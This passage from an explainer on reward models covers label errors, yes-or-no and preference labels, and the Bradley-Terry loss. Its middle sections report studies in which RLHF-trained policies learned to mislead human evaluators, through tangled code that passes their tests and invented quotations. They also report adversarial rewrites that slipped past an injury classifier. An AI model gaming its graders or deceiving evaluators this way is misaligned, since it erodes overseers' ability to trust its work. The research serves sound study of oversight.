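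The same may have happened with InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues say sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Lin and colleagues had trained a companion model to judge whether answers were informative, and it was strongly biased towards accepting long ones. This is only a likely explanation, because the acknowledgement doesn't include the cause or size of the overstatement.

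InstructGPT was trained on rewards from a model of human preferences, so it had no opportunity to learn GPT-judge's weaknesses, but GPT-judge's errors still changed. The change will probably be larger when a policy is trained against a correctness model.

### Asking about evidence

Checking whether an answer is true can take a labeller a long time. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) reduced this work by having the policy supply evidence for its answers. Their system, GopherCite, searches the web, answers a question and attaches an exact quote from one of the pages it found.

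Raters answered two yes-or-no questions about each answer: whether it was "plausible", meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation, and whether it was "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit to do so and quoted a page that makes the same claim. Raters marked this supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why.

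The raters also chose the better of two answers. Menick and colleagues used labels only from raters who had agreed with the researchers' choices at least 85 per cent of the time in a test. They finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 33,242 rated pairs. The loss averaged two terms, one for predicting which answer the rater preferred and one for predicting a single correctness label, which was "yes" if the answer was both supported and plausible. The reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the web page, so it had the same evidence as the raters.

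Menick and colleagues tested the reward model mainly by measuring how much it improved the policy's answers. On 115 factual questions, raters found the finetuned policy's first answer both supported and plausible 50 per cent of the time. This rose to 80 per cent when the reward model chose the best of 64 answers, close to the 83.5 per cent for human-compiled answers and evidence. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, selection raised the figure from 36 to 58 per cent, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning reached 67 per cent when the best of 16 answers was chosen. Because there were so few questions, each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points.

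The scores were also roughly comparable across questions. When GopherCite declined to answer the 30 per cent of questions with the lowest scores, more than 90 per cent of its remaining factual answers and more than 80 per cent of its explanations were supported and plausible.

However, supported answers were often false. On the TruthfulQA questions, raters found 59 per cent of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible, but only 22 per cent truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted an encyclopedia article on the company's slogan. The instructions told raters to reject answers they knew to be false. Their comments suggest they knew such answers were false, but they marked them as supported because a quotation backed them up. Menick and colleagues add that the quotation format encourages these answers, since few web pages state that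 Red Bull does not cause wings to grow.

An essay on the Corn Laws could fail in the same way if it quoted an 1846 pamphlet accurately but repeated its errors. A "supported" label is still useful because it covers the invented and irrelevant citations that a program can't detect, but it needs to be paired with a second label for whether the source is reliable.

DeepMind's next system, the chatbot Sparrow, used separate reward models for the two kinds of judgement. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese and colleagues (2022) wrote a list of rules for good conduct and asked raters about each rule separately. One reward model learned to predict whether a reply broke a given rule. Its input included the text of the rule, so a single network could learn from the labels for all the rules, an idea that later work took much further. Another model learned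 which replies people preferred. When people deliberately tried to make the trained chatbot break a rule, they succeeded 8 per cent of the time.

### A yes-or-no label for fiction

Yes-or-no labels can work well for stories when the question is narrow enough. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a model to detect injuries in fan fiction. Labellers read three sentences of a story and a one-sentence continuation by a language model, then answered "Was there an injury in the completion?" with yes, no or unsure. The instructions defined an injury as harm to a living person or animal, including illness and death, that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. The injury had to be new, or worse than the earlier sentences implied, and it had to begin before the continuation ended.

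The training set had 166,210 labelled continuations, about 10 per cent of them with injuries. Most continuations had only one labeller. Ziegler and colleagues finetuned DeBERTa, a 304-million-parameter language model, for one epoch. They wanted a cautious filter, so they treated "unsure" as "yes" and repeated the examples with injuries up to five times. Like the rebalancing described earlier, both choices push the scores above the true probabilities. This did no harm because they used the scores only to set a cut-off.

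The filter rejected any continuation with a score above about 0.2 per cent, an extremely strict cut-off. On roughly 100,000 new continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury, the different versions of the classifier missed only two or three injuries but rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. Their accuracy was therefore only about 75 per cent, while a program that always answered "no injury" would have been right 97.6 per cent of the time. The classifier is still a very good filter, because the policy can write another continuation whenever one is rejected. Readers who compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones liked them about equally.

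The classifier did much worse against people who were trying to fool it. Contractors rewrote snippets until the classifier passed them even though they still contained an injury. With a tool that suggested which words to change, each success took an average of 13 minutes, which rose to 26 after Ziegler and colleagues added such examples to the training data. In one snippet that got past the original classifier, a character insists that he is fine, and another tells him to look at his hand because "It's your only one!", which a person immediately understands to mean that he has lost the other hand.

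Labellers disagreed on 0.4 per cent of the ordinary test continuations and 10 per cent of the adversarial ones. The first figure is low partly because nearly all ordinary continuations plainly contain no injury. The second is probably closer to how often people disagree when the answer isn't obvious. An injury is much easier to define than a good ending, yet Ziegler and colleagues needed a paragraph of rules and a separate document of examples to define it.

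### From written comments to stated principles

A yes-or-no label doesn't record which criterion the labeller used. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most popular comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct. A model trained on approval from both has to learn an unknown mixture of humour and correctness. The paper's method, reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, therefore attaches a principle to each label. The reward model receives a prompt, an answer and a principle such as "clarity", and predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle.

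The labels came from comments that people had already written. NVIDIA, where Wang and colleagues work, had published a dataset of 40,821 prompts, each with two answers and up to three written comments on each answer. More than 7,000 people contributed. A typical comment might praise an answer for fixing a bug but say that the new code could use more explanation.

Wang and colleagues had the large language model DeepSeek-V3 turn each comment into a list of principles. For each principle, the model quoted the relevant words of the comment and recorded "yes", "no" or "partially". In the example above, it might record "yes" for resolving the issue and "no" for including inline comments. They discarded the 2 per cent of principles whose quotations did not resemble anything in the comment. They also discarded the 14 per cent marked "partially", because people mean very different things by "partly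 clear". Of the rest, 65 per cent were "yes".

In the last and much stricter filter, Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if everyone else who had commented on the same answer had raised a similar one. They matched principles using a model that measures similarity of meaning, since one person may write "accuracy" and another "correctness". This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that meant the same thing. The result covers 1,414 differently worded principles, more than half of them single words.

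These labels reflect human judgement only indirectly, so Wang and colleagues had three volunteers check 126 of them against the original comments. The volunteers' majority vote matched the extracted label 89 per cent of the time. The volunteers agreed only moderately with each other (Fleiss' kappa was 0.45), so some of the apparent errors probably reflect differences in interpretation. The consensus filter removes qualities that only one reader noticed. This gives cleaner labels for code and factual answers, but it might work poorly for fiction, because the one reader who noticed something may be the most perceptive of the three.

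The reward model started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Wang and colleagues finetuned it to answer "Yes" or "No", and they defined the reward as

$$r(x,y,c) = \log P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c) - \log P(\text{No}\mid x,y,c),$$

where *c* is the principle. This is the logit of a correctness model with one extra input. A reward of 0 means that the two replies are equally likely, and a reward of 2.2 means that "Yes" is nine times as likely as "No".

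### How much the principles help

For comparison, Wang and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. This type of model learns from preference pairs by assuming that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The researchers tested both models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which contain pairs of answers in which one is better, usually because it is correct. They also trained a model on yes-or-no labels for "helpfulness" alone, and tested the full model with its principle fixed at "accuracy of information" throughout.

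| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on comparisons | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes-or-no labels, "helpfulness" only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes-or-no labels, many principles, one fixed principle in the test | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Yes-or-no labels, many principles, principle chosen for each test category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The model in the last row scores higher than the Bradley-Terry model in the first row, by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. But for each category of test question, Wang and colleagues gave the last-row model the principle that best described what the category tests, and the Bradley-Terry model had no way to use a principle. With a single fixed principle, the advantage shrinks to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench, so much of the gain, especially on JudgeBench, comes from matching the principle to the category. This helps a developer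 who knows what matters for a given prompt, but it isn't evidence that yes-or-no labels contain more information than comparisons.

The model in the second row is the closest to an ordinary correctness model. Its labels were "yes" if all three people found an answer mostly or perfectly helpful, and "no" if all three found it slightly helpful or not helpful. It beat the Bradley-Terry model by 1.4 and 2.5 points. The 2.5-point difference is only around ten pairs, because JudgeBench has just a few hundred. On this evidence, one overall yes-or-no label does about as well as comparisons and perhaps slightly better.

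RM-Bench groups its pairs by how much style favours the better answer. In the easy pairs, the better answer is more elaborately written and formatted, while in the hard pairs the worse answer is. The Bradley-Terry model scored 89.2 on easy pairs and 64.2 on hard ones, which suggests it had learned to favour polish. The model with principles scored 85.5 and 80.5, and even the "helpfulness" model scored 72.2 on the hard pairs. Asking about one answer at a time, and about a named quality, seems to reduce the influence of style, though it slightly lowers accuracy when style favours the better answer.

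Both benchmarks mostly test correctness, so Wang and colleagues built a third, PrincipleBench, from 487 pairs in which three people agreed that one answer satisfied a given principle and the other did not. The model with principles scored 91.6 per cent and the Bradley-Terry model 89.5, a much smaller gap than on the other two benchmarks. The model with principles did better on clarity (90.6 against 84.4) and on avoiding repetition (100 against 89.7), but the Bradley-Terry model was slightly better on accuracy of information (91.5 against 89.4). Answers with a clear fault in one respect are often worse overall, which may be why the Bradley-Terry model did so well without using principles.

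Wang and colleagues also varied the strictness of the consensus filter, which usually left 33,000 training examples. A looser filter left 95,000, but the model trained on them scored 0.8 points lower on RM-Bench and 4.0 points lower on JudgeBench, so nearly three times as much data didn't make up for the noisier labels. A stricter filter left 11,000, and the model trained on those scored 1.7 points lower on RM-Bench and 2.6 points lower on JudgeBench, though it still outperformed the Bradley-Terry model on both.

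A user can give the trained model their own principle, so the method could in theory apply to stories. For example, the user might ask whether the ending follows from earlier events, or whether two brothers in the story speak differently from each other. The reward would still measure only the model's confidence that a reader would say yes, so it might not distinguish a good ending from an excellent one.

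Finally, Wang and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen3-32B, against each kind of reward. On Arena Hard v2, where a language model compares the policy's answers with those of a reference model, the score rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the yes-or-no rewards and to 47.5 with the Bradley-Terry rewards. On the creative tasks in another benchmark, WildBench, it rose from 68.6 to 71.7 with the yes-or-no rewards and stayed almost unchanged, at 68.4, with the Bradley-Terry rewards. The two rewards differed in more than their labels, though. The yes-or-no reward model in this experiment also wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, which takes over a hundred times as long as producing a single score, and it received a suitable principle for every prompt. Language models also did the grading, so it is unclear how much of the improvement human readers would notice.

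## What the model learns when the labellers are wrong

A correctness model predicts what a labeller will say. If labellers sometimes pass wrong answers or fail correct ones, the model learns to predict those mistakes too. Some mistakes do little harm because they leave the order of the answers unchanged. Others favour a particular kind of answer, and a policy trained on the model's scores can learn to write more answers like that.

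### How label errors enter the score

Suppose every answer is either correct or incorrect, which sets aside disagreements about taste. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is correct, given its text. In this section, *a* is the probability that a labeller marks an incorrect answer as correct, and *b* is the probability that a labeller marks a correct answer as incorrect.

An answer can get a "correct" label in two ways. It may be correct and pass, with probability (1 − *b*)*p*, or it may be wrong and pass anyway, with probability *a*(1 − *p*). The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model predicts the total probability of a "correct" label, so the learned score is

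$$s = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

If *a* and *b* are the same for every answer, the score is linear in *p* with slope 1 − *a* − *b*. Better answers still get higher scores as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. When *a* + *b* equals 1, labellers pass wrong answers as often as correct ones, so the score contains no information about correctness. When *a* + *b* is above 1, worse answers get higher scores.

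Uniform errors still shrink the differences between scores. When the error rates *a* and *b* are both 0.1, answers with *p* of 0.9 and 0.5 score 0.82 and 0.50, so the gap between them falls from 0.40 to 0.32. This doesn't affect best-of-*n* sampling, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as multiplying the drift penalty β by 1.25, which the developer can offset with a smaller β. The number of labels needed to detect a given difference in quality also grows, roughly as 1/(1 − *a* − *b*)². The developer needs about 1.6 times as many when both error rates are 0.1 and about six times as many when both are 0.3.

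A developer who knows the error rates, perhaps because experts have rechecked a sample, can correct for them with *p* = (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

### Errors that favour some answers

Real labellers are unlikely to make mistakes so evenly. They will probably mark a wrong essay as correct more often when it reads well and quotes its sources than when it is clumsily written.

An ordinary essay on the Corn Laws with *p* = 0.6 and both error rates at 0.1 scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58. A more persuasive essay has only a 0.4 chance of being correct, but if it is wrong, labellers pass it 60 per cent of the time. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1, it scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72, so the reward model prefers the essay that is less likely to be correct. Even a persuasive essay that was certain to be wrong would score 0.60, which is higher than the ordinary essay's score.

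More training data won't fix this error, since 0.72 accurately predicts the labellers' judgements. Testing the model on new essays won't reveal the error either if the same kind of labeller grades them.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the policy can raise its score by increasing either *p* or *a*. A small increase in *p* raises the score by 1 − *a* − *b* times that amount, while the same increase in *a* raises it by 1 − *p* times that amount. A gain in persuasiveness (*a*) therefore raises the score more than an equal gain in accuracy (*p*) whenever *p* is less than *a* + *b*. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1, this holds for every question the policy gets right less than half the time.

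### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used 150 hours of human evaluation to test whether training has this effect on people. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could check people's judgements.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python, trained them, and paid more for correct judgements.

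Wen and colleagues used three training rewards. For the reading task, one reward model learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments on that task, and another from general preferences collected by the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third model, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They based this rule on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's correlation with human judgements was 0.59, close to the correlation between two people's judgements (0.63) and higher than that of actual correctness with human judgements (0.49).

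On 250 questions per task, training barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter policies were right, but it considerably changed the evaluators' verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgements (%) | Wrong answers passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 to 58.5 | 41.0 to 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 46.7 to 70.2 |
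| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 to 45.7 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

The last column is an estimate of *a* from questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. On programming, the increase in *a* explains most of the increase in approval. If about 35 per cent of programs are correct, passing another 18.3 per cent of the wrong ones raises approval by about 12 points.

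On programming, the evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained policy's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on their tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The original policy's program passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests and had a mistake that was easy to find. On the reading task, the trained policy was better at inventing quotations and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

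As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same policies with a fully accurate reward, given only for the right answer or for passing every test. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators passed rose much less. On the reading task, the policy's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This suggests that errors in the reward caused the harm, since reinforcement learning alone didn't have the same effect.

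### A failed replication

The reading results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, with none of the story.

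A reward model in this position has little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones, so *a* + *b* is close to 1 and the score hardly depends on *p*. The policy can then raise its reward only by sounding more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed the story text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy didn't improve, but something else, perhaps the older model, contributed to the earlier fall in accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

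The critique also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, and the original team replied there. They said that withholding the story simulated labellers who have no time to read a long source, and that many developers with limited computing power have to shorten inputs. Labellers do face this time pressure, but the team didn't mention in the original paper that the reward models lacked the story, and most readers would have assumed they had it.

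The programming result holds up better. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Still, the result comes from ten evaluators and one small policy, trained against a rule that imitates human judgement. It shows that a policy can learn to exploit how people check its work, but gives little indication of how often this happens in ordinary training.

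### More labellers and better ones

Taking the majority of several labels for each answer reduces errors if labellers are usually right and make mistakes independently. If three labellers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, their majority label is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time.

Extra labellers remove random error but not an error that most of them share, and voting makes matters worse for the persuasive essay. When that essay is wrong, each labeller passes it with probability 0.6, so a majority of three passes it with probability 0.648. A model trained on the separate labels would give the persuasive essay 0.72 and the ordinary one 0.58. Training on majority labels would raise those scores to about 0.78 and 0.59, widening the gap from 0.14 to 0.18.

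The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study seem to have made largely the same errors. Between 71 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the policy was trained. If the extra mistakes had been random, about as many evaluators would have improved as got worse.

Expert labellers can help by lowering *a* for the answers that fool other people, and they needn't be perfect. If *b* stays at 0.1, the persuasive essay falls below the ordinary one once *a* drops from 0.6 to about 0.37. But experience alone doesn't guarantee this. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to review code containing planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took around 50 minutes per review, yet they missed many of the bugs. Their reviews were short, and they sometimes lacked knowledge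 of the software library involved.

Labellers' attitudes to AI may also affect their accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels suggested by an AI system. Those who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer of the system's errors in place. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

### Showing labellers a critique

Another approach is to show the labeller criticisms of the answer written by a language model. Checking a specific complaint, such as "the source on page 3 doesn't mention Peel", should be easier than finding the fault unaided.

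Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this on summaries of stories and articles. Some labellers saw eight critiques written by a model, while others worked alone. People had written some of the summaries to be misleading, each with a hidden flaw. Labellers who saw critiques found the flaw 45 per cent of the time, and those who worked alone found it 27 per cent of the time. The people who wrote these misleading summaries judged a similar share of each group's criticisms valid (71 and 73 per cent), so the labellers weren't simply accepting whatever the model wrote.

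The critiques also changed the ratings that a reward model would learn from, lowering the average for model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Even with this help, labellers missed the hidden flaw more than half the time. The critiques also left out some of what the model could detect. Its yes-or-no judgements were better than its critiques at picking out the better summary, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

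McAleese and colleagues extended the method to code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described them, so the researchers knew what each critique should catch. OpenAI then trained a critic, CriticGPT, on contractors' rankings of critiques. It caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases.

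CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. In the formula, true criticisms lower *a*, but false ones can raise *b*. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a labeller had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second labeller rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that much in only 6 per cent of cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 24 per cent comes only from answers that the critic had flagged, but it suggests that critiques can uncover errors that a second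 labeller would miss. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the improved labels, and they warned that critics might introduce new, consistent biases.

### When assistance spreads the model's errors

Later experiments support part of this optimism. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were worse than the models at answering exam questions but better at judging the models' answers. On one set of mathematics questions, a small model was right 46.1 per cent of the time. People who criticized its answers reached 53.1 per cent, and people who criticized its critiques reached 56.3 per cent.

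*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies a task closer to checking an essay's sources. Reviewers decided whether court files met a list of legal requirements, and an AI assistant gave them suggestions with citations to the file. Across 204 cases, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. Errors about the balance owed fell by 62 per cent.

Other results, which separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong, are less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. The people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's answer was correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

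*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested two kinds of help, one that showed a model's leading answers and one that split each question into parts and mostly filled in the answers. With help, the accuracy of committees of people fell from about 36 per cent to 21 or 22 per cent on questions the model had got wrong, and rose by 7 to 12 points on questions it had got right. The help may not account for the entire change, because the study compared conditions without a clean experiment.

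If the assistant and the policy make similar mistakes, assistance raises *a* for the wrong answers the policy tends to write, which are the ones a reward model most needs labelled correctly. Average accuracy can hide this because it may rise even as people correct fewer of the model's errors. Assistance may work better when it gives labellers something to check, such as a citation or a specific criticism, than when it proposes an answer, which is easy to adopt. None of these studies isolates that difference, so a developer should test any assistant on answers the policy is known to have got wrong.

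### Learning from questions that people can judge

Developers can also avoid unreliable labels by training the reward model only on easy questions, where *a* and *b* are small, and using it to score answers to hard ones. Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* by training reward models on levels 1 to 3 of a five-level mathematics benchmark and scoring solutions to problems from levels 4 and 5. When they used such a reward model to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter policy reached 52.5 per cent on a test of 500 problems, with human supervision only on the easier levels.

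These reward models scored the steps of a solution as well as the outcome. This may have helped them transfer from easy problems to hard ones, since a hard algebra problem contains many of the same steps as an easy one. Essays may not divide as neatly into shared steps. A reward model trained on essays about famous events could learn that familiar sources are reliable, and then fail on a question whose best evidence is in an obscure archive. The developer also needs trustworthy labels for at least some hard questions to measure how well the model transfers.

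*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) grouped mathematical problems by how easily a program could verify their answers, then trained policies on each group with two kinds of reward.

| Reward | Easy-to-verify problems | Hard-to-verify problems |
|---|---|---|
| Program comparing with a reference answer | 39.63 | 35.67 |
| Language model, no reference answer | 41.18 | 43.41 |

When a program judged the answers, training on hard-to-verify problems gave the worse result, which the paper attributes to less accurate rewards. When a strong language model judged them, the same problems gave the better result. Training on questions that are hard to check can therefore be worthwhile if the judge is good enough. But a problem that is hard for a program to check may be easy for a mathematician, so this result only indirectly supports scoring answers that people can't judge.

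### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Even a perfectly accurate answer key accepts faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, and such reasoning can be common. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) tested a 7-billion-parameter policy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The policy got the right answer 59 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 judged the reasoning valid in only 19 per cent of those correct solutions. GPT-4 was given the relevant facts, and its verdicts agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own (Cohen's kappa was 0.62).

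If solutions with wrong answers also have invalid reasoning, about 11 per cent of all solutions are valid and 89 per cent are not. The answer key accepts 48 of every 89 invalid solutions, so when it is used to label reasoning, its *a* in the formula is about 0.54, even though it marks every answer correctly. Yes-or-no questions are an extreme case because a guess is right half the time.

Kawabata and Sugawara trained correctness models on answer-key labels and had them choose among five solutions to each question. One had a correct answer and valid reasoning, two had correct answers with invalid reasoning, and two had wrong answers. On StrategyQA, the model picked the valid solution 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random choice. Replacing the positive training examples with solutions whose reasoning GPT-4 had approved improved this figure but left the rate of correct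 answers largely unchanged. A developer who measured only final answers would therefore have missed both the original fault and the improvement.

They also tried a filter that needed fewer resources. The policy compared its own correct solutions in pairs, and the winner of the tournament became the training example. This raised the share of valid choices from 30 to 39 per cent on StrategyQA and from 39 to 53 per cent on a set of science questions. But too many rounds of comparison risked favouring longer solutions.

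Reinforcement learning on outcomes doesn't reliably fix the reasoning either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on 40 reasoning tasks with automatically checked answers. They measured whether cutting the written reasoning short would change the policy's answer, and whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Training improved accuracy, but the first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. On many tasks, the policy's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Adding both measures to the reward improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy.

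A historian's label for an essay on the Corn Laws will reflect the argument only if the historian is asked to judge it. Suppose an essay correctly attributes the repeal of the laws to the Irish famine, but bases this on an invented letter from Peel. A historian asked whether the conclusion is right would pass the essay, but one asked whether the evidence supports the conclusion would fail it, provided they looked for the letter.

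## Learning a score from ranked answers

Readers can judge a story by rating it, usually from 1 to 5. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used such scales. It also cites Belz and Kow, who argued in 2010 that rating scales are unintuitive and produce low agreement. They added that most statistical measures don't suit the results, because the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

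### What a rating measures besides the story

Suppose a generous reader would give story A a 5 and story B a 4, while a strict reader would give them a 3 and a 2. Both readers think A is better. But if only the strict reader scores A and only the generous reader scores B, A gets a 3 and B gets a 4, and a model trained on these scores will learn to score B higher.

Prompts cause a similar problem. A prompt about two brothers selling a boat gives a writer more to work with than a prompt about a stapler, so even the best stapler story may get a lower rating than a mediocre boat story. A model can then predict ratings fairly well by learning which prompts lead to good stories, but this doesn't help it choose among four stories about the boat.

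A simple way to write this is

$$u = q + g + e + \varepsilon,$$

where *u* is the rating, *q* is the story's quality relative to others for the same prompt, *g* is the reader's generosity, *e* is the ease of the prompt and ε is chance. If one reader judges two stories for one prompt at the same sitting, *g* and *e* are the same for both, and the difference is

$$u_1 - u_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2).$$

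How generously a reader scores can also drift, for instance after ten weak stories in a row. In *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), experienced assessors of creative writing received all the stories at once and could change earlier ratings, which limits this drift. Their agreement was still only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, weighted to penalize large disagreements more, and a correlation of 0.58 between two sets of overall scores.

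The clearest example of a constant offset comes from *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026), in which three language models scored the same interactive stories from 1 to 5. The gap between these judges was roughly constant across the nine models that had produced the stories, so the judges differed mainly in leniency and largely agreed about which stories were better. The gap between human readers' scores is unlikely to be as constant.

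A yes-or-no label has the same offsets, because each reader is in effect comparing *u* with their own pass mark, which can also drift. A side-by-side comparison removes the offsets and the effect of readers using more or less of the scale, since someone who gives only 3s and 4s can still say which story is better. It does not remove differences in taste.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

To turn two scores into the chance that a reader will prefer one story, the Bradley-Terry model gives each story a positive strength and assumes that its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is *e* raised to the power of the story's score *r*, then

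$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

where ≻ means "is preferred to". The middle step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the first story's strength.

Training makes the readers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a preferred story *y_w* and a rejected story *y_l*, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice:

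$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

This loss is the cross-entropy loss for correctness labels, with the difference between two scores replacing the single logit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. The software scores both stories with the same network, subtracts one score from the other and adjusts the weights, without needing a target for either score.

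Suppose stories A, B and C have scores of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. A scores 0.5 more than B, so the model predicts that A will beat B with probability 0.62. A scores 1.5 more than C, which gives it a predicted probability of 0.82 of beating C. B scores 1.0 more than C, which gives it a predicted probability of 0.73 of beating C.

The loss is 0.20 if a reader prefers A to C, as expected, and 1.70 if the reader prefers C. The derivative of the loss with respect to the difference in scores (the preferred answer's score minus the other's) is σ(difference) − 1. Its size determines how strongly training changes the scores, and it equals the probability the model gave to the other outcome, which is 0.18 when A wins and 0.82 when C wins.

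If a fraction *q* of readers would prefer the first story, the expected loss is lowest, as with correctness labels, when the prediction matches that fraction. This means that σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) = *q*, or

$$r_1-r_2=\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

When three of four readers prefer the first story, the ideal difference between the two stories' scores is log 3, or about 1.10. When readers split evenly, it is 0. When they are unanimous, there is no ideal difference, because a larger one always lowers the loss further. Many datasets have only one verdict per pair, which makes every pair look unanimous. The model learns moderate differences only because similar pairs have opposite verdicts and because training stops before it can memorize each pair.

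### A score without a zero

Now add a constant *c* to the score of every story written for one prompt. The difference between any two becomes

$$(r_1+c)-(r_2+c)=r_1-r_2,$$

so every predicted probability and every loss stays the same. The comparisons contain no information about *c*, which could be different for every prompt. Stories A, B and C could just as well have scores of 101, 100.5 and 99.5. They might be three publishable stories or three that nobody would finish, and no score marks the point at which a story becomes good enough.

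Adding a constant to a correctness model's logits changes its loss. Suppose the model gives an essay a probability of 0.80 and the developer adds 1 to the logit, which raises the probability to 0.92. If 80 per cent of labellers accept essays like this one, the loss goes up. The labels therefore fix the zero point of the scale, where a logit of 0 means that half of the labellers would say "correct".

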